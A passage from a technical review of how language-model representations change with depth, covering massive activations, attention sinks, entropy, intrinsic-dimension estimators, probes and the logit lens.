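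Entropy fell below 0.5 and the sink rate approached 1 at about the same depth where the length of the BOS vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In Pythia 410M, the jump came at layer 5 regardless of the prompt. In training checkpoints of the Pythia models, the three patterns appeared together at around step 1,000 of 143,000.

Gemma 7B reaches the same state differently. All its token vectors start out very long, and early layers shorten all except the BOS vector. This fits the theorem, which depends on the ratio of the lengths rather than on the length of the BOS vector alone.

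To measure how closely the curves move together, the team standardized each one within its model and took the differences between successive layers. Changes in BOS length and entropy had an average correlation of −.9 (standard deviation .18 across models). Changes in BOS length and in the next layer's sink rate had a correlation of .58 (standard deviation .25).

Entropy correlates more strongly with BOS length than the sink rate does, but its correlation is less informative about the models. Entropy is calculated from a matrix that includes the BOS row, so a large change in that row's length must change the entropy. The sink rate is calculated from attention weights instead.

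The ablation is more informative than either correlation. It removes the feed-forward block's update to the BOS vector at the layer where the massive activation appears (the first layer in LLaMA3 8B) but keeps the attention update.

| LLaMA3 8B | Normal | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy after the ablated layer | about .02 | .4–.5 |
| Sink rate | .85–1.0 | 0 |
| Length of BOS vector relative to other tokens | about 100 times | at most 2 times |

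The paper's text gives the entropies in bits, but its plots label them as normalized entropy, which has no unit. If they are normalized, .02 matches the worked example with 100 tokens, and .5 would mean an effective rank of the square root of the maximum, or 10 for a matrix of rank 100. The ablated model therefore has no deep drop, but its vectors are still far from evenly spread.

Since BOS no longer dominates after the ablation, the ablated model's entropy is a reasonable substitute for the missing measurement of entropy without the BOS row. It suggests that massive activations cause most of the drop in LLaMA3 8B. However, the ablation also removes the sinks, which changes what later attention blocks write. The ablated model's content vectors therefore differ from the normal model's, and could be more or less spread out.

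The same kind of ablation also raised the entropy in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M. These two models develop massive activations in more than one stage, and removing a single stage restored only part of the entropy. In Pythia 410M, the attention sinks remained after the massive activations were removed, which counts against the paper's broader claim that massive activations cause both compression and sinks.

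### How massive activations form and lead to sinks

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B have 64 blocks. In this model, block 4, a feed-forward block, writes extreme values into a few coordinates of a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values forward, while later blocks change the same coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Block 62 then writes values of about the same size but opposite sign, which largely cancel the original ones.

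The extreme values come from the form of the feed-forward block. In Llama models, this block computes two projections of its input and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. For a token that develops a massive activation, the nonlinear function in between has almost no effect, so the output is approximately quadratic in the input. In an affected coordinate $k$, one direction $u$ accounts for nearly all of the output:

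$$\mathrm{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(u\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $h$ is the normalized input, whose squared length is the model's width $d$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $u$. A token with a cosine of 0.9 gets 81 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.1. Only a few coordinates have a large $\lambda_k$, and they all have nearly the same $u$, so they spike together in almost fixed proportions.

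Normalization then turns a massive activation into an almost constant input for the next block. Suppose one coordinate has the peak of 2,622 measured in LLaMA2-7B and the other 4,095 have the median value of 0.2. Ignoring learned scales, normalization turns these into about 64 and 0.005. Differences between prompts are small next to the peak, so they have almost no effect on the token's key. A head can therefore learn queries that match this key in any text. The BOS token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to BOS adds almost nothing to the residual stream, much like the BERT heads that attend to [SEP].

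Massive activations can produce this constancy even when the first token varies. Qwen3-4B has no special BOS token, so its first token comes from the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) found that this token's vector becomes massive at layer 7 and afterwards points in nearly the same direction for different inputs. Within that layer, normalization amplifies the first token more than the others, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it much further. Attention sinks appear in the next layer.

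Shi and colleagues attribute massive activations to a single layer in each model, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found multiple stages in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two early blocks for Qwen2.5 7B. A single origin is therefore common but probably not universal.

Massive activations and sinks often occur together, but a model can have one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing where and how the model normalizes its vectors, and the sinks remained. They report that they could suppress either one alone without making the model worse at predicting text. They attribute the sinks mainly to the dimension of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts.

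The entropy part of the account by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore holds for any architecture, because a sufficiently long BOS row must lower the entropy of the matrix. Whether such a row also produces a sink depends on how the model is built and trained, so a high sink rate alone is not evidence of low entropy.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these measurements to propose a general account of depth, which divides a model into three phases at the layers where massive activations appear and fade.

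| Phase | Approximate depth | BOS vector | Typical attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Not yet dominant | Spread over many tokens |
| Compress | 20–85% | Much longer than the others | Largely on BOS |
| Refine | 85–100% | Closer in length to the others | Often on the same or the previous token |

The phase boundaries vary, and in some models the first phase lasts only one layer. The last phase occurs mainly because content vectors grow, starting at around 40% to 60% of the depth. The ratio of the BOS vector's size to that of the others falls from over 1,000 to less than 10, so entropy can rise again.

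To measure mixing, the team computes the entropy of each row of a head's attention weights and averages over the rows:

$$\mathrm{Mixing} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(-\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}\right)$$

Attention entropy differs from matrix-based entropy in that it describes the attention weights rather than the token representations. A row with all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and a row with equal weight on four tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats.

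The score, averaged over heads, starts at .70 to .75 and falls to between .3 and .4 after the first few layers. The paper's formula is not normalized. In nats, a score of .7 would mean attending equally to just two tokens, so these values indicate broad mixing only if they are fractions of the maximum possible score.

The team also compared prompts with strong and weak sinks, chosen from 20,000 web texts. Mixing in the early layers was almost the same for both groups, but sink strength differed in the middle and late layers. This supports the idea that early mixing is fairly fixed and that later heads adjust to the text. In the last layers, Bloom 1.7B returned to broader mixing, while the other models moved towards narrow patterns. The team thinks this is probably because Bloom is the only one of the six models without rotary position encoding.

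These measurements don't establish that mixing halts in the middle layers. A head counts towards the sink rate if it gives BOS an average weight of at least 0.3, which leaves up to 70% for other tokens. Low row entropy is also ambiguous, because a head that copies the one relevant word from far back in the text scores 0, the same as a head that attends only to BOS.

Knockout experiments by Geva and colleagues show that information about the subject still moves to the last position at these depths. Most heads may contribute little there while a few carry the information that decides the answer. It is safer to describe the middle phase as having less mixing on average.

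The team's explanation of what each phase does is also a hypothesis. In it, early mixing builds context, the compressed phase keeps high-level content in a few directions, and the last phase adds the detail needed to choose a token. The worked example gives a reason to doubt the proposed role of the compressed phase. When BOS dominates the matrix, the strongest direction is that of an almost constant vector, which can hold very little of a prompt's content.

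### Rank collapse in pure attention

Rank collapse also produces low entropy, but by making the token representations alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward blocks drive the matrix of token representations towards rank one, at a rate doubly exponential in depth.

The cause is repeated averaging. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each layer replaces each value with .75 of itself plus .25 of the other. The values become .25 and .75 after one layer and .375 and .625 after two. The difference halves at each layer, so about .1% of it remains after ten. In real attention, the weights also become more even as the vectors become more alike, which speeds up convergence. Rollout's drift towards the first token is a version of the same process under a causal mask.

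Residual connections slow the collapse. If each token adds the average to its old value, the values become .25 and 1.75. The difference relative to the mean is 75% of what it was, and after ten such layers about 6% remains. Feed-forward blocks can also push vectors apart, so the theorem about pure attention doesn't imply that a complete transformer will collapse.

The bound on anisotropy covers both rank collapse and massive activations. In rank collapse, the alignment $a$ approaches 1. With a massive activation, the length ratio $c$ becomes very large, and $a$ can be zero. Both push $p_1$ towards 1, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. They can be distinguished by recomputing the entropy after deleting the massive rows or scaling all rows to the same length. The entropy stays near zero if the tokens have collapsed and rises if one long row caused the drop.

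Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that sinks help prevent excessive averaging. When a head gives most of its weight to a token with a near-zero value vector, it adds little of the other tokens' content to a position. If they are right, the layers with the lowest matrix-based entropy could be the best at keeping content tokens distinct. Testing this would again require computing the entropy without the massive rows.

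### Whether models benefit from the drop

Rizwan and colleagues found that sentence embeddings in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models separated meanings poorly around the entropy minimum, at 40% to 60% of the depth, and did best in later layers. If low entropy reflected useful compression, we would expect the best representations where entropy is lowest. The result conflicts with Skean's account and with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found that performance on embedding tasks peaks in the compressed phase.

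Part of the weakness could come from Rizwan and colleagues averaging the vectors of all tokens to build embeddings for these models. If the average includes BOS, a massive activation would make the embeddings of different sentences look more alike. But they saw a similar weakness in the middle layers of KaLM, an embedding model without a causal mask, even though they used its last token instead of an average and its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. Embeddings can therefore weaken in the middle layers without a drop in entropy.

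A model can also avoid the drop. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained language models whose middle layers are narrower than the early and late ones. In their 2-billion-parameter version, the layers narrow until three quarters of the way through and then widen again. A narrow layer reads and updates only some of the coordinates in the residual stream and leaves the rest unchanged.

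In a constant-width model with the same number of parameters, normalized entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers. In the variable-width model, it fell in the early layers but stayed higher from the middle layers to the output. The variable-width model also had a slightly lower training loss (2.726 compared with 2.751).

Wu, Sieberling and colleagues measured entropy over the full residual stream, including the coordinates that narrow layers leave unchanged, so some of the spread in the middle layers may come from values written by earlier layers. The higher entropy still indicates that no massive activation gave one row 99% of the squared length, because that would make the entropy low whatever the other rows contained. The comparison shows that a model can avoid the drop in entropy and still predict text at least as well, but it does not show that higher entropy improved the loss,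 because the two models also differ in the width of their layers.

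## Estimating intrinsic dimension layer by layer

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data points locally. Principal components and matrix-based entropy count straight directions, so they can miss compression when the data lie on a curved surface.

A sheet with only two degrees of freedom can have an effective rank of 40. For example, suppose two numbers, $s$ and $t$, each running from 0 to $2\pi$, fix every point on the sheet, and each point has the 40 coordinates $\cos ks$, $\sin ks$, $\cos kt$ and $\sin kt$, for $k$ from 1 to 10. If $s$ and $t$ vary evenly and independently, all 40 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so each principal component explains 2.5% of the variance. Any small enough patch of the sheet is still almost flat.

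### The nearest-neighbour estimate

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates the dimension from such small patches. It uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. If the points have the same density throughout the ball of radius $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The chance that it lies within the smaller radius $r_2/m$ is then $(1/m)^d$, so

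$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-d}$$

This is a Pareto distribution. Writing $\rho_i$ for the ratio $r_2/r_1$ at point $i$, the log-likelihood of $N$ independent ratios is

$$\ell(d) = N\ln d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\rho_i$$

Its derivative is $N/d - \sum\ln\rho_i$. Setting this to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

For four points with ratios $r_2/r_1$ of 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.15, the natural logarithms are 0.182, 0.095, 0.262 and 0.140. Their sum is 0.680, so the estimated dimension is 4/0.680, or about 5.9. The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 50% for four points and 1% for 10,000. Duplicate vectors have to be removed first, because they make $r_1$ zero and the ratio undefined.

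In higher dimensions, the two distances become more alike. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.12 in six and 1.035 in twenty. Multiplying all vectors by the same constant leaves the ratios, and therefore the estimate, unchanged.

An older method, the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel, works in the same way but uses the distances to the first $k$ neighbours, with TwoNN as the case $k=2$.

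### Changing the neighbourhood size

The estimate can depend on how far away the neighbours are. A sheet of paper looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at somewhat larger ones. If someone crumples it into a ball, it looks three-dimensional again at distances larger than the folds. Noise in stored representations acts like the paper's thickness, raising the estimate at small distances.

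The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator (GRIDE) makes this scale adjustable. It replaces $r_2/r_1$ with the ratio of the distances to neighbours $2k$ and $k$. Under the same assumption of constant density, now out to neighbour $2k$, the ratio $\rho$ has the density

$$f(\rho) = \frac{d\,(\rho^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\rho^{d(2k-1)+1}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For $k=1$, this reduces to the TwoNN distribution. For larger $k$, a computer finds the $d$ that maximizes the likelihood.

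The researcher computes the estimate for $k = 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$ and looks for a range where it stays roughly constant. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) chose this range by eye for each combination of model and dataset, then used one $k$ for all layers. For ordinary text, their values of $k$ ranged from 16 to 128. Halving or doubling $k$ hardly changed the shape of the results.

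### The rise and fall across layers

In most transformers studied, the estimated intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers, peaks and then falls. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues applied TwoNN to the ESM-2 family of protein models and to iGPT, which generates images pixel by pixel, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). They averaged the token representations of each protein or image into one vector per layer. Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE on the last token's vector in five language models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

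| Models | Peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 35M, 650M and 3B parameters | about 20, 25 and 32, in the first third | plateau at 5–7, then a rise towards the output |
| iGPT, small, medium and large | about 25, 28 and 32, in the early layers | about 22 at 40% of the depth; a second, lower peak in the two larger models |
| Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B | from layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20 | a second peak near the end, as high as the first only in OLMo |
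| OPT-6.7B | from about layer 17 to layer 23 | a smaller second peak |

In the language models, the estimates are in the tens, compared with 4,096 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports a similarly low dimension, 1–3% of the width, in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For a width of 768, this would be about 8 to 23 dimensions. Mabrok calls the profile across layers an hourglass and describes it as universal.

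The measured shape also depends on which vectors the researcher collects. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, compared MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE on the last token of multiple-choice prompts in 28 models. The intrinsic dimension of the feed-forward blocks' outputs rose to a clear peak and then fell, while that of the residual stream changed more gradually. For most models, the peak was close to the layer where converting the vectors into vocabulary scores first gave a confident answer.

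Two controls by Cheng and colleagues link the peak to learned language processing. When they shuffled the words of each corpus, which keeps word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the estimate stayed low throughout the network. In checkpoints of Pythia, the estimates grew and the peak sharpened during training. Valeriani and colleagues found that in ESM-2 the early peak formed before the low plateau during training.

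### Where abstract content appears

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a model first completes an abstract analysis of the text. They trained small probes on each layer. Probes for surface properties, such as sentence length or which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, lost accuracy through the peak. Probes trained to detect swapped neighbouring words, clauses in the wrong order or an out-of-place word reached their best or near-best accuracy within the peak and kept roughly that accuracy in later layers.

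They also found each text's nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up how close that neighbour ranked at the first layer. Nearest neighbours around the peak had often been far apart at the first layer. But vectors at a model's peak layer were good predictors of the neighbours at other models' peak layers.

When intrinsic dimension began to peak at an earlier layer, next-word prediction tended to be better (rank correlation .65 between the peak's starting layer and prediction error, p = .01). Higher peaks also tended to go with lower prediction error, but this correlation was weaker (−.46, p = .09). Both correlations use 15 combinations of five models and three corpora, so they rest on only five independent models.

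Valeriani and colleagues place the abstract content after the peak, where the dimension is low. They measured what share of an input's nearest neighbours had the same label. In ESM-2, the share from the same protein superfamily, excluding close relatives, rose during the peak, reached about .8 on the plateau, and fell to .4 in the last layer. In the largest iGPT, the share from the same image class was highest, at .35, near the dimension's minimum at 40% of the depth. In a preliminary test on Llama-2-70B, whose dimension profile has three peaks, texts grouped best by sentiment at the first minimum.

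The two sets of results may be compatible. A probe can learn to read a direction that has little influence on distances, whereas the neighbour test scores high only if the property strongly affects which vectors are close together. Abstract content could therefore be readable at the peak and become the main basis of similarity only afterwards. Probe accuracy stays high when the dimension falls, which fits this account. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method, including the choice between the last token and an average, explain part of the disagreement. Running both tests on the same vectors would show how much each difference matters.

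### Counting effective features

Another way to measure how much a layer represents is to count features instead of dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature's share is its activation summed over many samples, divided by the total for all features. The number of effective features is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of these shares, so it works like effective rank with features in place of singular directions. For example, three features with shares of .5, .25 and .25 count as 2.8 effective features.

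In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features rises in the early layers, falls in the middle, rises again and drops at the end. Bereska and colleagues compare this with the hump in intrinsic dimension that earlier work found in image networks, but the match is only partial because of the second rise. The largest count is in one of the first feed-forward blocks. It is 5,600 effective features out of 21,000 active ones in the paper's text, but 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption.

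Both values are far above any possible dimension, since 10,000 features at 20 per neuron means only about 500 neurons, and the dimension can't exceed the number of neurons. A position on a circle has one degree of freedom, but a dictionary could cover the circle with 100 features, each active on a short arc. So feature count and dimension can rise and fall together even though they are different quantities. The count also depends on the dictionary's size and the penalty used in training, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only layers analyzed with the same settings.

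### The Lipschitz objection

Nearest-neighbour estimators are known to give values that are too low in high dimensions. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many points, about a million times as many for $d=20$, so the neighbours in a realistic sample are never very close. Researchers often respond by treating the estimates as lower bounds and comparing layers only with one another. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that even this comparison fails:

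1. Each layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the inputs.
2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension of a distribution.
3. TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all target the pointwise dimension.
4. The estimates rise in the early layers.
5. The estimates therefore do not track the true dimension, even up to a consistent bias.

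Pointwise dimension describes how quickly the probability in a small ball shrinks with its radius:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln P(B(x,r))}{\ln r}$$

Here $P(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a random point falls within distance $r$ of $x$. For points spread evenly over a flat surface, this probability is proportional to $r^2$, so the limit is 2.

The second premise follows from this definition. A Lipschitz map $f$ sends the ball of radius $r$ around $x$ into the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$, so the second ball contains at least as much probability as the first. Taking logarithms preserves this inequality, but dividing by $\ln r$ reverses it because $\ln r$ is negative for small $r$. The constant $\ln L$ becomes negligible as $r$ approaches zero, so the dimension after applying $f$ is at most the dimension before.

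The argument applies most directly to convolutional image networks, where researchers measure all of a layer's activations and each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's. Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimates rise in these networks too. In ResNet-34, they rise even within a single class of images, so mixing classes with different dimensions does not explain the increase.

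### Does the argument hold for attention?

Standard self-attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, so it does not meet the first premise in general. Schulte and Rügamer reply that it is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. This is reasonable because a trained model with a limited prompt length has a finite number of possible inputs, so the Lipschitz premise does not exclude attention from the theorem.

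However, the theorem applies to a map from one complete set of representations to the next, while studies of language models usually measure only the last token. That token's next vector also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. Suppose each prompt consists of two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first position starts with the vector $(a,0)$ and the last with $(b,0)$. If attention copies $a$ into the second coordinate of the last position, its vector becomes $(b,a)$. The last token's vector now has two degrees of freedom instead of one, although the full pair of vectors had two both before and after.

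The last token's dimension can therefore rise even if the layers are Lipschitz, because the theorem limits it only to the dimension of the whole input sequence. The theorem also does not rule out a rise between layers in the averaged vectors of Valeriani and colleagues, since the average at one layer does not determine the average at the next. The same is true of the feed-forward outputs of Joshi and colleagues, because each block reads the residual stream rather than the previous block's output. Schulte and Rügamer nonetheless apply the theorem to last-token vectors when they describe the rise in Llama, Mistral and Pythia as a contradiction.

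### Discrete text has dimension zero

Their second argument about language models avoids this problem. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so the set of all possible prompts is countable. A deterministic model maps these prompts to a countable set of vectors at each layer, and any countable set has dimension zero.

The formula for pointwise dimension shows why. If a vector has probability $c > 0$, every ball around it has probability at least $c$, however small the radius. As the radius shrinks, the numerator stays between $\ln c$ and zero while the denominator goes to minus infinity, so the limit is zero. This holds for last tokens, averages and complete sequences, even if the layers are not Lipschitz.

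The result is correct, but the strict definition is of little use for text because it gives a dimension of zero for the input, for every layer and for an untrained model. Stored images also come from a finite set, but Schulte and Rügamer treat this as a technical approximation to continuous light. They see no natural way, however, to move smoothly from one token to another.

Mabrok instead assumes that the possible vectors at each layer lie on a smooth surface of low dimension, so the dimension is a property of the surface rather than of the sampled vectors. But the sampled vectors alone do not determine the surface, since a smooth curve can also pass through any finite set of points. An estimate of 20 dimensions for a layer is therefore best read with the neighbourhood size and number of prompts used to produce it.

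### What the estimates can still describe

An estimate from a sample describes the data at the scale of the distance between neighbouring samples, where even a Lipschitz map can raise the estimate. For example, if 100 points are spread evenly over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001, neighbours are typically much farther apart than the strip is wide, so TwoNN gives a value near 1. Stretching the width by a factor of 1,000 turns the strip into a square and raises the estimate to about 2, although the true dimension was 2 throughout. The estimates therefore indicate roughly how many directions vary enough to affect which points are neighbours.

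Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the rise, using the last token of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. Model width cannot be the cause, because it is the same at every layer. The average cosine similarity between prompts was also nearly constant, at around .2 in Llama and Mistral and .8 in Pythia. The distances to neighbours grew with depth, much as the lengths of the vectors did. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which brought the ratios of their distances closer to 1 and raised the estimates.

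Growth in new directions can raise the estimate, but growth in length alone cannot, because scaling every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged. Suppose the squared distances from a point to its first two neighbours are 1 and 1.21, so the ratio of the distances is 1.1. If a layer adds an unrelated update to each vector, at right angles to the existing differences, all squared distances increase by about the same amount. If that amount is 1, they become 2 and 2.21, and the ratio falls to about 1.05. If this happened at every point and the neighbours stayed the same, the estimate would rise from about 10.5 to 20.

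This fits their finding that matrix-based entropy follows a very similar profile, rising in the early layers and falling later. They computed the entropy from an across-prompt matrix after subtracting the mean vector. The two profiles are also similar in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They conclude that the dimension estimates probably reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions.

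This conclusion is based on the similar shape of the curves, but the two measures can differ. For example, the curved sheet at the start of this section has an effective rank of 40 and an intrinsic dimension of 2. One could test the conclusion by rescaling the main principal components of each layer to equal variance and estimating the intrinsic dimension again. If the peak disappeared, uneven variance would be a likely cause of the peak. If it remained, the estimates would reflect structure that entropy does not capture.

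### Why entropy can fall where dimension peaks

The rise in entropy seems to contradict the drop that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reported in middle layers. Their compressed phase spans roughly 20% to 85% of the depth. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimension within this range, from about layer 7 to layer 20 of 32. Both teams studied LLaMA3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast.

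The matrices are different, however.

| | Entropy that drops in the middle | Entropy that follows the dimension estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Rows | all tokens of one prompt | the last tokens of many prompts |
| BOS row | included | absent |
| Mean subtracted | no | yes |

The within-prompt entropy drops mainly because the BOS vector becomes far longer than the other token vectors and dominates each prompt's matrix. A matrix of last-token vectors from different prompts has no BOS row, so its entropy can rise at the same layers when those vectors spread out over more directions.

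Subtracting the mean also contributes to the contrast, but it cannot be the only cause, because the BOS row dominates the within-prompt matrix even after centring. In Pythia, the average cosine between prompts is about .8, so if the vectors have equal length, one shared direction holds at least about 80% of the total squared length. The across-prompt entropy would therefore be much lower without centring. Centring makes less difference in Llama, where the cosine is about .2.

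Cosine similarity shows a similar contrast between the two types of matrix. According to Schulte and Rügamer, Viswanathan and colleagues found that in Llama, the similarity between tokens of the same prompt increases with depth, while the similarity between the last tokens of different prompts hardly changes.

This explanation is still an inference from how the two matrices are built. Testing it would require computing both entropies for the same model and prompts, with and without centring, and repeating the within-prompt calculation without the massive rows. Nearest-neighbour estimates would also help because, unlike entropy, they hardly change when one vector out of 10,000 is extremely long.

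## What a later layer still contains

To learn which facts about a prompt can still be recovered from a later layer's vectors, researchers train a decoder for a particular fact, estimate how much information the layer shares with the input, or try to reconstruct the input itself. Matrix-based entropy and intrinsic dimension don't measure this, because they describe the shape of a cloud of token representations.

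### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe predicts a label from the representation $x$ at one layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

The language model's weights stay fixed. Training on labelled examples adjusts only the probe's $W$ and $b$. The researcher trains a separate probe for each layer and compares the probes' accuracy on new examples.

High accuracy from a linear probe means that flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't decode. Suppose the label is "yes" for the points (1,1) and (−1,−1) and "no" for (1,−1) and (−1,1). The two coordinates determine the label, but no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly.

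A probe can also learn to solve a task that the model has not solved. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assign each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, it can memorize a label for each word, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the representation.

### Projecting vectors onto the vocabulary

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It treats an intermediate vector as if it came from the last layer. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, write it as

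$$\mathrm{LL}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}_f(x)\,D)$$

where $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the final layer normalization and $D$ is the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

The logit lens works only if the intermediate layer already stores information in directions that the output matrix reads. Suppose a vector is (1,0) after a singular subject and (−1,0) after a plural one, and the output matrix reads only the second coordinate. A probe separates the two cases perfectly, while the logit lens gives singular and plural verbs the same probability. If the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, the vectors become (1,1) and (−1,−1), and the logit lens can distinguish them too, even though the amount of information has not changed.

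The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for such differences between layers. It applies a learned affine map before the projection:

$$\mathrm{TL}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{LL}(A_\ell x + b_\ell)$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

Katz and Belinkov use the plain logit lens rather than the learned maps, partly because those maps apply only to vectors between layers and they also want to read the parts of an attention block. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts and compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens of each head with those of the attention block, the whole layer and the final output. The lists shared few tokens when Katz and Belinkov projected a head's summed value vectors directly, but clearly overlapped when they first multiplied the vectors by the head's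 output matrix. This overlap grew with depth, then dropped in the last layers. Value vectors therefore need this multiplication before being read as words.

For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention block in GPT-2 raised the projected probability of "Tokyo" from below 1% to 25%. The two largest heads in that block projected to "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities".

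Projecting one part on its own can also mislead. In the indirect object task described earlier, where the right answer is "Mary", an attention block in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small wrote a vector that projected mainly to "John", with "Mary" at about 2%. After the model added this vector to the residual stream, the stream's projection gave "Mary" almost 93%. The model adds vectors before it applies the softmax, so the probabilities projected from separate parts do not add up to those of the whole.

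### Different decoders, different best layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied all three decoders to ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found different best depths.

| | Linear probe | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training uses | Labelled answers | No training | The model's own final predictions |
| Accuracy by depth | Highest at 25–75%, then lower | Mostly flat until about 50%, then rising | Much like the logit lens |

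The logit lens's predictions also improved with depth on Wikipedia articles, with perplexity falling from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the output. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The probe's advantage over the tuned lens in the middle layers more likely comes from what each learns to predict than from a difference in flexibility, since both use a learned affine map. The probe only has to separate the answers, whereas either lens must give the words of the right answer a high probability. Middle layers can therefore contain features that identify the answer before either lens can decode its words.

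Late layers may still contain the answer even though the probe's accuracy declines there, since the model itself answers best at the output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that late layers discard linear features useful for classification in order to prepare a specific token. The way the probes were trained may also contribute to the decline. Every probe had one pass over the data at the same learning rate, but vectors grow longer with depth, which can change how quickly a probe learns. Training each probe until its accuracy stopped improving would show how much this matters.

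Rizwan and colleagues instead used probes to identify the token that the model read at each position. Their probe applies an affine map to the vector and compares the result with every token's input embedding. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the output.

Another experiment tested whether distances between sentence vectors reflect meaning. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that reused many of its words but meant something else. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third. With vectors averaged over tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, where token identity was also hardest to read, so the loss of word identity there did not bring a better representation of meaning.

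The best layer also depends on the task. Scores for classification and retrieval dipped at mid-depth, reranking scores stayed nearly constant, and clustering scores generally improved with depth, though noisily. Averaging over many tasks can hide such differences, which may partly explain the conflict, mentioned earlier, with the mid-depth peak that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found when averaging over 32 embedding tasks in other models.

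### Mutual information

Mutual information appears to avoid the choice of decoder, since it counts everything that a representation $T$ reveals about an input $X$:

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\log_2\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} = H(T) - H(T \mid X)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of the representation and $H(T \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains when the input is known. If there are four equally likely prompts and the representation reveals only whether the prompt is one of the first two, the mutual information is 1 bit out of a possible 2.

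The data-processing inequality limits how this quantity can change with depth. If a network computes $T_2$ from $T_1$ without looking at the input again, then

$$I(X;T_2) \le I(X;T_1)$$

The data processing inequality implies that a later layer can't recover information that an earlier one has lost. This limit applies to all the vectors of a layer together. The vector at a single position can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions.

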